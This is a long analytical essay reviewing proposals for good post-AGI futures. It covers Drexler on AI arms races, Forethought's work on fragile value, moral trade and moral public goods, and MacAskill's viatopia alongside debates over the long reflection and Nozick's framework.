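An article in TIME compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and would do so carelessly, so it is better to sprint first. Here the riches increase the danger because they tempt people to run.

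Many ways of getting ahead do not threaten growth in total wealth, such as buying mineral rights, hiring the best engineers or lobbying for favourable property laws. The prospect of a thousandfold gain does little to discourage countries or companies from these moves, because the losers' holdings still grow along with everyone else's, as in the example where the limit stays at 27%.

One reply is that an early lead hardly matters when everyone is growing fast. *gradual paths to collective flourishing* (Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5, 2026) gives an example in which Alice starts with two units of wealth and Bob with one, and both holdings double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each level of wealth only a year after she does. This is reassuring if Bob cares about his standard of living, but much less so if Alice can use her larger holdings against him, or if those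 who start ahead use their lead to make it permanent, a risk raised in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*.

Actors must also believe beforehand that the growth is likely. Suppose an actor sees a 10% chance that total wealth will reach 1,000 and a 90% chance that it will stay at 1. Sharing gives the actor half of the total, a successful seizure gives 90% of it, and a failed seizure leaves the actor with 0.5 and no growth. Under logarithmic utility, the highest risk of failure the actor would accept in attempting a seizure is 46%, compared with 8% if the growth were certain. If the actor sees only a 1% chance of growth, the figure is 89%.

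Even a government that expects abundance may arm itself if it thinks its rival is sceptical, because a sceptical rival has more reason to attack. In the 2018 talk, Drexler therefore hoped for a situation in which everyone knows that everyone else sees the advantage of changing course.

### Preparing to change course late

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), Drexler developed his earlier idea of preparing policies in advance into a "late pivot", in which governments would carry on competing until the risks became impossible to ignore. Meanwhile, analysts would work out defensive systems, verification methods and draft agreements, and unofficial talks between rival countries would spread the ideas. Drexler thinks the change in military forces might take years, or in some scenarios only months.

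A contingency plan is a fair answer to the problem of belief, since it is useful even to people who doubt they will need it. It is a weaker answer to the scramble, because it lets the competition continue through the period when a lead is most valuable. The timing would also be delicate, because leaders would have to be alarmed enough to act before either side was so far ahead that it preferred to keep competing.

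Drexler replies that nobody will be able to count on winning. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, published in May 2025, he argues that governments cannot know which AI methods will succeed, what their rivals have built in secret or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that spent years inside critical American infrastructure before its discovery in 2023. If one side did become confident of victory, the other might expect to lose and strike first, perhaps by detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable data centres. Drexler therefore thinks uncertainty pushes rivals towards cooperation.

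Uncertainty about who would win a conflict need not make rivals cautious, and could just as easily encourage them to gamble. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) simulates individuals competing for resources without knowing exactly how strong their rivals are. Conflict becomes more common as that uncertainty grows, and as the prize becomes more valuable relative to the cost of fighting. The model leaves out diplomacy and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't settle how governments would behave.

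If the other side is slow to see that a deal is in its interest, Drexler would pressure it. *Coercive Cooperation* borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises a punishment, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. Drexler prefers to warn rivals that an arms race could destroy them. This fits the rule that supporters of a plan should not worsen the alternative to win agreement. But he also says that a state whose rival refuses mutual security would naturally step up its military preparations, and the rival may find that hard to tell from a threat.

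### Whether defence can be made to win

The most direct response to the scramble is to make seizure fail. Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 propose coalitions of people and AI systems that invest in secure software, early detection of pandemics and other protections, until anyone who attacked the members would lose more than they gained. The coalitions would also provide benefits that only members can use. This matters because a failed attacker who still received an equal share of the growth would have lost nothing by trying.

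Abundance and defence could then reinforce each other. If an attacker who fails loses all the growth, defences need to stop only about 8% of attempts to deter a seizure when total wealth is 1,000, but about 59% when it is 1.5. These figures apply only to attackers with logarithmic utility who judge their chances correctly.

Drexler thinks the usual meaning of "defence-favoured" (that protecting something costs less than attacking it) is too narrow, because it assumes that both sides build offensive and defensive weapons on a similar scale. Two rivals could instead agree to build enormous numbers of defensive weapons and very few offensive ones, and verify each other's compliance. Defence could then prevail even if each defensive weapon cost more than the weapon it had to stop. But the rivals would need to cooperate before they were secure, so verification would have to work well while they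 still distrusted each other.

The likely order of events makes this harder. In a footnote to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects provably secure software to come first, followed by tools for verification, then enormous productive capacity, and then rapid deployment of new systems. Overwhelming defences would come last because they depend on all of these. If he is right, the factories that could produce abundance, or weapons, will exist before the defences that are supposed to make abundance safe to share. Verification tools would arrive before the factories, and rivals could use them to limit what the factories make in the meantime.

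Nobody knows whether defence can gain this advantage. Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 call it an empirical question and guess that the answer is yes, partly because the universe holds so many resources that expanding elsewhere may use up fewer of them than fighting. They concede that their plan fails if one actor gains a decisive lead over everyone else. They still recommend working on defence, because if attack turns out to have the advantage, there may be little anyone can do.

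## When people want fundamentally different things

Drexler's model assumes that both rivals want the same thing, more resources for themselves. But people also disagree about what resources are for. One group might want to fill distant galaxies with happy people while another wants to leave those galaxies untouched, and they would still disagree even if both groups became a thousand times richer.

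Most of the theoretical work on this problem is about near-best futures and whether people with different values could all get most of what they think possible. Even if they could not, there might still be a future that nearly everyone prefers to the present.

### How one flaw can spoil a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles between extinction, which has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which has a value of 1. A guaranteed future that is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction has a value of 0.3. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

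They suggest that this value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are five factors and a society scores 70% on each, its overall score is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It would need about 87% on every factor to be mostly great and about 98% to be near-best. One very low score makes the overall score low, however high the others are.

The low scores could come from mistakes that the inhabitants never notice. Future people might create vast numbers of beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or projects, which would be a mistake if friendships and projects are much of what makes a life good. Or they might support rich, effortful lives, and so waste most of their resources if only pleasant experience counts. Often no option is safe on every view. For example, keeping most of space as a nature reserve would be ideal on some environmentalist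 views, but a nearly total loss on views that value flourishing lives.

To show how rare high totals could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each of five scores at random between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 3%, and a future that beats 99.9% of the others is worth 48%. If 48% counts as the best feasible result, fewer than one future in 60 reaches half of it.

These figures assume that the factors are independent. Moorhouse (who posts as finm) notes in the discussion below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary by MacAskill and finm (2025), that the expected value can be much higher if the factors are correlated. They might be correlated because a society's wisdom affects how well it does on all of them. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth one-sixth instead of one thirty-second, even though the average score on each factor would be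 the same. Nobody has measured how correlated these factors are.

Multiplying the factors is also an assumption. If value were their average, the society with 70% on each would score 70%. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a life in which everything goes well except for severe depression. This comparison fits a civilisation less well than it fits one person, because people in a varied society might be able to leave a community that suits them badly. The scores also stop at 0, so the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says the essays left out such futures to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill do not think them very unlikely.

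Carl Shulman also objected, in the discussion with MacAskill and finm, that if the future depends on a great many factors, people who fix one will still get the others wrong. With five factors at 70% multiplied together, perfecting one raises the total from 17% to 24%. With 100 such factors, the total stays below a trillionth. MacAskill replied that the objection works for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. Since no one knows which number is closer, planners can learn little from the model about how much they would gain by solving any one problem.

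### Which moral views make the target small

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument starts from how value grows as a civilisation gets more resources, and does not use factors.

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a civilisation that used every reachable galaxy could miss most of the value, because some uses of resources probably produce far more value than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a preliminary survey as a hint of how large these differences might be. Over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence for a claim about how whole galaxies are used, though the claim is plausible.

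Someone who finds the linear view absurd might say that value has a ceiling, which a happy society around one star could approach. This makes a good future easy to reach only if the ceiling is low and applies only to the difference humanity makes. If the ceiling applied to the whole universe, and the universe contains countless other civilisations, humanity could affect only a tiny stretch of the value curve. A tiny stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so the view would behave like a linear one.

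How such a view treats suffering and other bad things also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that x star systems of good lives are worth x/(x + 1). One star system is then worth 0.5, exactly the threshold for a mostly-great future. Now suppose humanity fills 10²² star systems, all wonderful except one, which is as bad as the others are good.

If the view counts goods and bads separately, the good systems contribute almost 1 and the bad one contributes −0.5, so the whole civilisation is worth no more than the single happy star system. With two bad systems, the total falls to about a third. If the view instead subtracts the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, the total is almost exactly 1.

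Only this last kind of view makes the target large, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to accept. It implies that a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equal misery cancel out, so adding one happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

In a comment to MacAskill and finm, OscarD suggested a version that avoids this jump. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, so one more happy star system hardly changes the result. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but replied that the view probably makes early extinction look attractive. The value of good futures levels off, while the harm in bad ones keeps growing.

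The case for a small target therefore rests on rejecting each alternative as implausible, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own intuitions conflict with this conclusion. They strongly prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. A reader who trusts the intuition more than arguments about ceilings and distant galaxies could reasonably reject one of the premises instead.

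People who are unsure which moral view is right must also choose a common scale for comparing the views. An example in *No Easy Eutopia* gives equal weight to three views, a linear one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two with ceilings on which it is worth 0.8 each. Simple averaging gives just over 0.5, but it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Other reasonable assumptions give the linear view far more influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the choice of scale can change which of two policies looks better.

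People who all prefer common-sense utopia to the present could still disagree about whether it achieves most of what is possible or almost none of it. This would become a practical problem when some wanted to stop there and others wanted to go on.

### Why today's agreement may not last

People can reach a rare outcome by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers found them because they were trying to fly. Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people would find and pursue a near-best future in the same way.

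People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. The essay argues that much of this agreement exists because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A person who cares only about pleasure and a person who cares only about getting what they want will both favour curing malaria. But once everyone is healthy and rich, and technology can reshape minds, the first might choose a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which could be almost worthless to the second.

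Social pressure also makes people seem more alike than they are. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Groups that no longer needed one another's trade or goodwill would have less reason to conform.

People also haven't reflected for long. *Convergence and Compromise* compares them to walkers who set off from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. In comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Moorhouse accepts that drawing this idea in two dimensions was arbitrary, and says that views would diverge even faster with more dimensions. The larger assumption is that the walkers have no common destination. If good arguments draw people towards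 the same conclusions, more reflection will bring them closer together. The analogy therefore illustrates divergence but gives no evidence that it will happen.

The essay's evidence comes from views about what morality is. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers might discover the same moral truths, especially with AI advisers that reason better than any human. But the truths could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, some will avoid learning anything that would require a sacrifice. If such beliefs do not, people may accept the truth and ignore it, as many already do when they believe they ought to give more to charity.

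Antirealists deny that there are such independent truths. On one common version, what is right for you depends on what you would want after reflecting in the way you think best. This brings morality closer to what people are willing to do, but it removes the main reason to expect them to agree. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

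The argument under antirealism is persuasive only if people must agree very closely. *Convergence and Compromise* assumes the small target from the earlier essay, so two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of happiness may each see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. If the target is larger, rough agreement could be enough.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* takes a more optimistic view, predicting that people will converge on questions such as whether slavery is wrong. Other differences, such as a preference for chocolate or vanilla ice cream, matter less because individuals can choose for themselves. Leaving the choice to individuals seems right for most differences in how people live, but it doesn't help decide which minds anyone may create, because some people may regard others' private choices as moral catastrophes.

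In the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, OscarD suggests that a few people who sincerely look for moral truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse replies that the most persuasive views may not be the best ones, even among people who reason well.

As people get richer, they might give more to moral causes because their personal wants are already satisfied. So far the effect seems weak. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may be planning to give later. But people with enormous fortunes could also develop new personal wants that can never be fully satisfied, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

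### Trading between moral views

People who never agree may still be able to trade. In a moral trade, people with different moral views each get more of what they think is good. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering in return, and both will think the world has improved.

The gains from trade could be enormous if people want different parts of the universe. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other 20 billion or so galaxies, so each side would get almost everything it wanted. Groups could also trade if one wants resources sooner than the other, or is more willing to gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

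Some pairs of views are also "resource-compatible", meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group values only bliss and another values mainly wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Such combinations are much less useful when both views are linear and very specific about what is valuable. Suppose two groups each control half of all resources. Acting alone, each gets 50% of what it could achieve with all the resources. If they pool their resources to make something that scores 80% on both views, each gets 80%. If the best combination scores only 40%, they do better apart. Even a perfect combination would only double what each group could get alone.

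Similar views can be especially hard to combine. *Convergence and Compromise* describes two hypothetical believers who agree that worship matters more than anything but worship different gods. Each could gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

A linear view that gains nothing from trade will achieve a share of its potential roughly equal to its share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. By that guess, if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. The guess is not based on data, and not all altruists would hold the same view.

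Trade also requires that many views are still represented when bargaining starts. If 10% of people hold a particular view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has a 35% chance of including none of them. The chance of including too many of them does not make up for this, because people whose views are well suited to trade need only a small share of power to get most of what they want. Majorities can also block trades by banning things they care little about but a minority values highly.

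Given this work, a description of a shared future has to include a way of dividing resources, rules for exchanging them and some assurance that everyone will keep to the bargain. The parties do not need to agree on what a good society looks like. But the Milky Way example works only because each side is indifferent to what happens in the other's territory. If the majority objects to what the minority does in distant galaxies, the two sides want incompatible things again.

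### How threats could cancel the gains

Caring about what others do also makes people vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob may agree in order to prevent this, but he is still worse off than if Alice had never existed, so his consent doesn't show that the arrangement benefits him.

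Even a few threats that people carry out could do great damage. In a footnote, Forethought compares two cases in which 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% go to the worst possible ones. If a unit of bad cancels one unit of good, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, out of a possible 100. But if a unit of bad outweighs 100 units of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing.

The table summarises what *Convergence and Compromise* concludes about the chance of a mostly-great future through trade, assuming that nothing else, such as a dictatorship, prevents trade.

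| View of value | If nobody carries out threats | If people carry out some threats |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no ceiling | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely, especially if bads weigh heavily |
| Low ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely |
| Low ceiling, bads subtracted from goods first | Likely | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily |

Existing laws against blackmail offer some protection, but they do not cover every threat of this kind. A person can often threaten to do something lawful that others find appalling. A stricter law would need a definition of harm that people with different values could accept.

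Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little public research exists because people fear that writing about threats could encourage them. The verdicts in the right-hand column therefore show what would follow if people carried out threats, not how often they would do so.

After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of a future in which humanity survives from below 1% to 5–10% of the value of the best feasible future. Trade is a large part of the reason for the increase. The estimate is a personal judgement, and in the summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* he says it leaves out the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

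### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade between linear views looks more promising if the parties share even a weak preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) develops this idea. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to extreme poverty in distant countries. Nobody wants it enough to pay for it alone, but everyone may be better off if they all contribute.

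In the paper's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves or to create flourishing civilisations. Each values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of flourishing and cares nothing about other people's simulations.

Without an agreement, everyone runs simulations, and each person gets a value of 1. If they all switch to flourishing civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies, with each galaxy worth one-thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of simulations. That gives each person a value of 1,000.

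The gain from switching is the number of people divided by how strongly they prefer their private project. If they preferred it ten million times as much, each of them would get a value of only 0.1 by switching, and they would be right to refuse.

A second example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is what they spend on basic goods for themselves, y is what they spend on private projects and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The table shows where the money goes.

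| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends $400 on basic goods, because beyond that another dollar adds less than the 0.025 it would add if spent on a private project. A dollar spent alone on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if all 10 billion people agree to match one another, each dollar someone gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to the giver. That is twice what a dollar spent on a private project adds, so everyone drops their projects and cuts spending on basic goods to $100.

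Spending changes completely, but people gain much less than in the first example. With equal shares of $10,000, coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, slightly less than double.

The outcome also depends sharply on how many people join the agreement. People in this example value private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so an agreement among 4 billion people with the same preferences would put no money into the shared good. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. The case for sharing power among billions rather than thousands depends on these ratios, which are guesses about the preferences of people who may be vastly richer than anyone alive.

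### When the result fails

Under some of the other preferences the paper tests, coordination doesn't increase spending on the shared good. For example, people might give a fixed share of their income to moral causes, whatever those causes achieve. If everyone always gives 5%, they will still give only 5% under an agreement that makes each contribution achieve 10 billion times as much. Forethought notes that people today behave somewhat like this, since they rarely give a larger share of their money after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar.

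Spreading power can also reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person needs one unit of resources to fully satisfy their private wants, and won't contribute to the shared good until then, even if everyone else would match their contributions. If a single ruler controls two million units, they keep one and spend 1,999,999 on the shared good. If a million people split the same resources equally, each gets two units and keeps one, leaving only a million for the shared good.

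With more gradual diminishing returns, the order depends on whether people can coordinate. Suppose each of 100 people has a utility of √x + 0.1√g, where x is private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. Solving Forethought's equations for this case gives the following shares:

- If the 100 people act separately, 0.01% of resources go to the shared good.
- A single ruler with the same preferences gives 1%.
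- If the 100 people coordinate, they give 50%.

Distributing power without a way to coordinate can therefore be the worst arrangement for achieving shared goals. A dictator might still be worse overall, since the calculation leaves out how a dictator would treat other people.

These models show that a weak common preference could shape most of the future, but they also all assume that people have one. If people's values diverge completely, there is nothing for them to fund together. Forethought adds that the common preference might be for something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. A group with shared values might also be easier to threaten, because one threat can frighten all its members.

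### Who would pay

Each person in the million-person example would most like to keep their own simulations while everyone else creates flourishing civilisations. This kind of free riding is a problem for all public goods, and Forethought's researchers found it surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary agreement.

A contract could be written to take effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then gain by holding out, but one mistake or one stubborn person would stop it from taking effect. If each of a million people had an independent 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that all of them signed would be effectively zero.

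A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile, but each person may hope that enough others will sign without them. The paper models 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract takes effect, each person gets benefits worth $9 and each signer pays $1, but the chance of that happening is only about 33%. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as spending on themselves, each person would get benefits worth $900 for each dollar a signer pays, but the contract has only about a 0.001% chance of taking effect.

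These odds apply to a single, simultaneous decision. People might do better if they met repeatedly and could see who had contributed, though the researchers say they have spent less time on such arrangements. Advanced technology could also create new ways to cheat. People who expected a contract might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, leaving others no reason to ask them to contribute.

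The paper also considers cooperation without a contract. If the universe contains many distant beings who reason alike, each could treat their own choice to contribute or free ride as evidence that the others will do the same. This solution, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, works only for people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that enough such beings exist.

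For cooperation among people on Earth, Forethought favours governments that can tax their citizens and spend the money on goods the citizens vote for. Some people would then have to pay for things they do not value. Voters might also prefer a narrower goal to a universal one. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world, they would value an agreement among a billion compatriots ten times as much as one among all 10 billion people.

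## End states, waystations, frameworks and procedures as targets

People who disagree about the ideal society might still agree on an interim state in which to stop and think, rules for living apart, a division of resources or a procedure for deciding later. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts such goals into destinations and generators. A destination specifies what the future contains and succeeds only if society reaches it. A generator specifies conditions or a process and leaves the contents open. It succeeds as long as society can keep correcting its course, even if the result would look strange to people alive today. The two conflict most over lock-in, because securing a destination may mean closing off alternatives that a generator is meant to keep open.

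| Target | Fixed now | Left open | Success | Likely objectors | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described end state | What society will contain | The route | Society matches the description | Anyone with a different ideal | The ideal turns out to be mistaken |
| Waystation | Conditions for choosing well later | The final society | Society can find and reach a near-best future | People who lose by waiting | Society never moves on, or drifts into lock-in |
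| Framework with a right to leave | Rules between communities | How each community lives | Anyone can leave, and nobody imposes an ideal on others | People who find some communities' practices intolerable | Nobody can enforce the right to leave |
| Division of resources | Who controls what | What each party does with its share | Each party gets most of what it wants, and keeps it | Anyone who cares what happens in another party's share | The strongest party takes the rest |
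| Procedure for working out people's wishes | Whose wishes count, and the method | What the procedure recommends | People would endorse the result on reflection | People who reject its authority | A wrong answer looks right |

### Described end states

The common-sense utopia described in *No Easy Eutopia* is an end state. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed a narrower one, in which gene editing and similar techniques remove the biological causes of pain and depression. Future minds would experience different degrees of bliss instead of pleasure and pain. Researchers could check whether this goal had been reached by finding out whether anyone still suffered. But someone who thinks grief is the right response to a death would object even if the technology worked perfectly.

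The leaders of AI companies usually describe a good future by its achievements, such as cured diseases, plentiful energy, better education and less work. Nearly everyone would welcome these. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats them as a baseline that most other visions take for granted, but doubts that society could stop there, because someone would push the technology further. These descriptions also leave open who would govern.

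A description of a future tends to lose supporters as it becomes detailed enough to plan from. If it has ten features and 95% of people accept each one, independently of the others, only about 60% will accept all ten. In practice support would fall more slowly, because people who like one feature probably like related ones.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes describing a good stopping point instead, which people can often do without knowing the final destination. In his Forethought essay, he compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but can see that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to high ground before choosing a route.

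The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill extends the idea to whole societies. His list, which he calls provisional, has five goods that would help a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- plentiful material goods
- advanced science and technology
- ways of cooperating that prevent war and other destructive competition
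- the means to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds five conditions that would help society steer its course. Society would keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making would help people realise what they value, and these arrangements would be hard to overturn.

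MacAskill faults the piecemeal approach for not settling whether to speed up AI or slow it down, and the first list has the same gap. Faster progress would serve the first two goods and slower progress might serve the last, but he doesn't say how to weigh them. One reader of the essay asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions from piecemeal reform, since reformers already pursue most of these goals. The best answer is probably that the two differ on the steering conditions. A piecemeal reformer has little reason to stop the first settlers from claiming distant galaxies, because nobody suffers from the claim yet, while someone aiming for viatopia would want to keep that decision open.

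It is also hard to tell whether a society has become a viatopia. A viatopia is on track for a near-best future, but MacAskill starts from the premise that nobody knows what such a future looks like. Planners can check only whether a society has the listed goods and conditions, and must trust that these lead to a near-best future as he expects.

The January 2026 essay was the first of a planned series on what a good goal might be. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists later essays, up to late April, on an international project to build very capable AI and a global convention to govern its development, but none with viatopia in the title. MacAskill said a little more in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded that February. He said the main open questions are who should hold power (humans, AIs or future generations), how widely to spread it, and when and how to make major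 decisions. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which in his view set up a process that allowed experiments instead of fixing a particular outcome.

He favours spreading power widely. He accepts that the opposite view is not insane, because if many actors could each cause a catastrophe, having only a few powerful ones might be safer. But he thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and hear too little criticism to correct them. He adds that people who reach absolute power tend to be unusually cruel, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

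MacAskill therefore thinks that if governments build superintelligence, a coalition of democracies would be safer than the United States alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is 1 in 3,125, but the chance that at least one would is 67%. So the coalition is safer only if a single authoritarian member cannot take control of the project. MacAskill expects the members to guard against this with rules that forbid their AI from helping anyone stage a coup. He also concedes that concentration of power is the main worry about such a project.

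### Whether markets with redistribution would be enough

The reader who asked how viatopia differs from piecemeal reform also suggested that a well-run market economy might already qualify as a viatopia, because nobody has to decide in advance what it will produce. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating the market and would tax activities that harm bystanders. The reader cited the welfare theorems of economics to argue that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

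The reply was that the theorems prove less than this. The first is that a competitive market without failures reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, but a world in which one person lives splendidly and eight billion live in misery can be Pareto-optimal. The second is that, under certain technical conditions, markets can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome, including the best one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. That redistribution might have to be enormous, and much of the benefit would come from it rather than from the market.

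The reader agreed that transfers matter and settled on the more modest hypothesis that markets, competition policy and redistributive taxes may be enough, and that existing institutions are a better starting point than new ones designed from scratch.

The market proposal seems reasonable for ordinary goods. It is less convincing for moral public goods, which people acting separately fail to fund, and for animals and future generations, who have no money to spend. Someone would also have to decide how much to redistribute and collect the tax from whoever owned the most powerful AI. The proposal therefore also depends on who holds power, a question MacAskill leaves open.

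### The long reflection and the decisions it postpones

Before viatopia, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted a more specific waystation called the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He hoped to find a goal that people with very different values could all support.

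Stocker objects that humanity could not become safe without first making the decisions it wanted to postpone. To remove the risk of nuclear war, the world might need a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. To prepare for the debate, people might enhance their own intelligence, a possibility MacAskill himself raised. But people would want to debate world government and human enhancement before deciding on them. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry describes a related argument that reducing the risk of extinction and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages.

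A reflection would also be hard to sustain. About 500 generations would have to give up opportunities for the sake of distant descendants. A group could gain by leaving early to claim the galaxy, and others who expected this would have a reason to leave first. If the chance of someone breaking the agreement were 0.1% each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it could face an annual risk of only about one in 14,000. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold people to the agreement, and creating those would be another momentous decision.

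Computers might shorten the long reflection. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many every second. But humanity could make irreversible mistakes while building such a machine, and moral philosophy may need more than extra computation. Aristotle defended slavery, on which his society depended. Philosophers in the long reflection might likewise fail to see what was wrong with the practices that had made their own society possible, such as creating and destroying trillions of AI minds.

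The economist Robin Hanson (2021) attacks the proposal more broadly in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that many small, ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would need far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block that decision, and the regime might last forever.

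Ord replied in July 2026 or later, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a related proposal by Dai (2026). He said Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the debate was over. They would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and take each one if people judged it safe enough. Ord would also avoid a formal structure for the debate, since philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one. He agreed that it is a simplification to say society would remove every danger before reflecting. Society would end the immediate dangers, build defences and deal with slower dangers as they appeared.

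Ord's version needs much less control than the one Hanson attacked. But ordinary change would continue, and if Hanson is right about how it accumulates, it would irreversibly alter institutions and values before the largest questions were settled. Ord welcomes a messy process of moral change, but that process could also make people's values worse. Someone would still have to stop every government and company from building superintelligence, perhaps for thousands of years. Even a small annual chance of failure would matter as much for that ban as for the wider agreement.

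Another possible reply to Hanson is to allow any change that people could in principle reverse. This does not draw a clear line, because with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Some defenders instead accept the risk of an endless reflection because they think extinction would be worse, as would a future in which economic competition destroys most of what people value.

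Dai questions the order of the stages for a different reason. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy and strategy, overconfident about both, driven by status and easy to manipulate. Even if society were safe from every other danger, its members could still talk themselves into a terrible decision, so it would not be secure until people had largely corrected these flaws. Ord replied that he sees correcting them as part of the long reflection.

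### Communities that anyone may leave

People can share a framework for coexistence without ever agreeing on an ideal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single kind of society would be best for everyone. He proposed letting people form whatever communities they liked, provided that nobody had to join and anyone could leave. One community could abolish private property, and another could regulate its members' every hour. Communities that suited nobody would lose their members, so people could discover good ways of living without a central planner. Nozick thought the framework needed only a minimal state, which would protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts.

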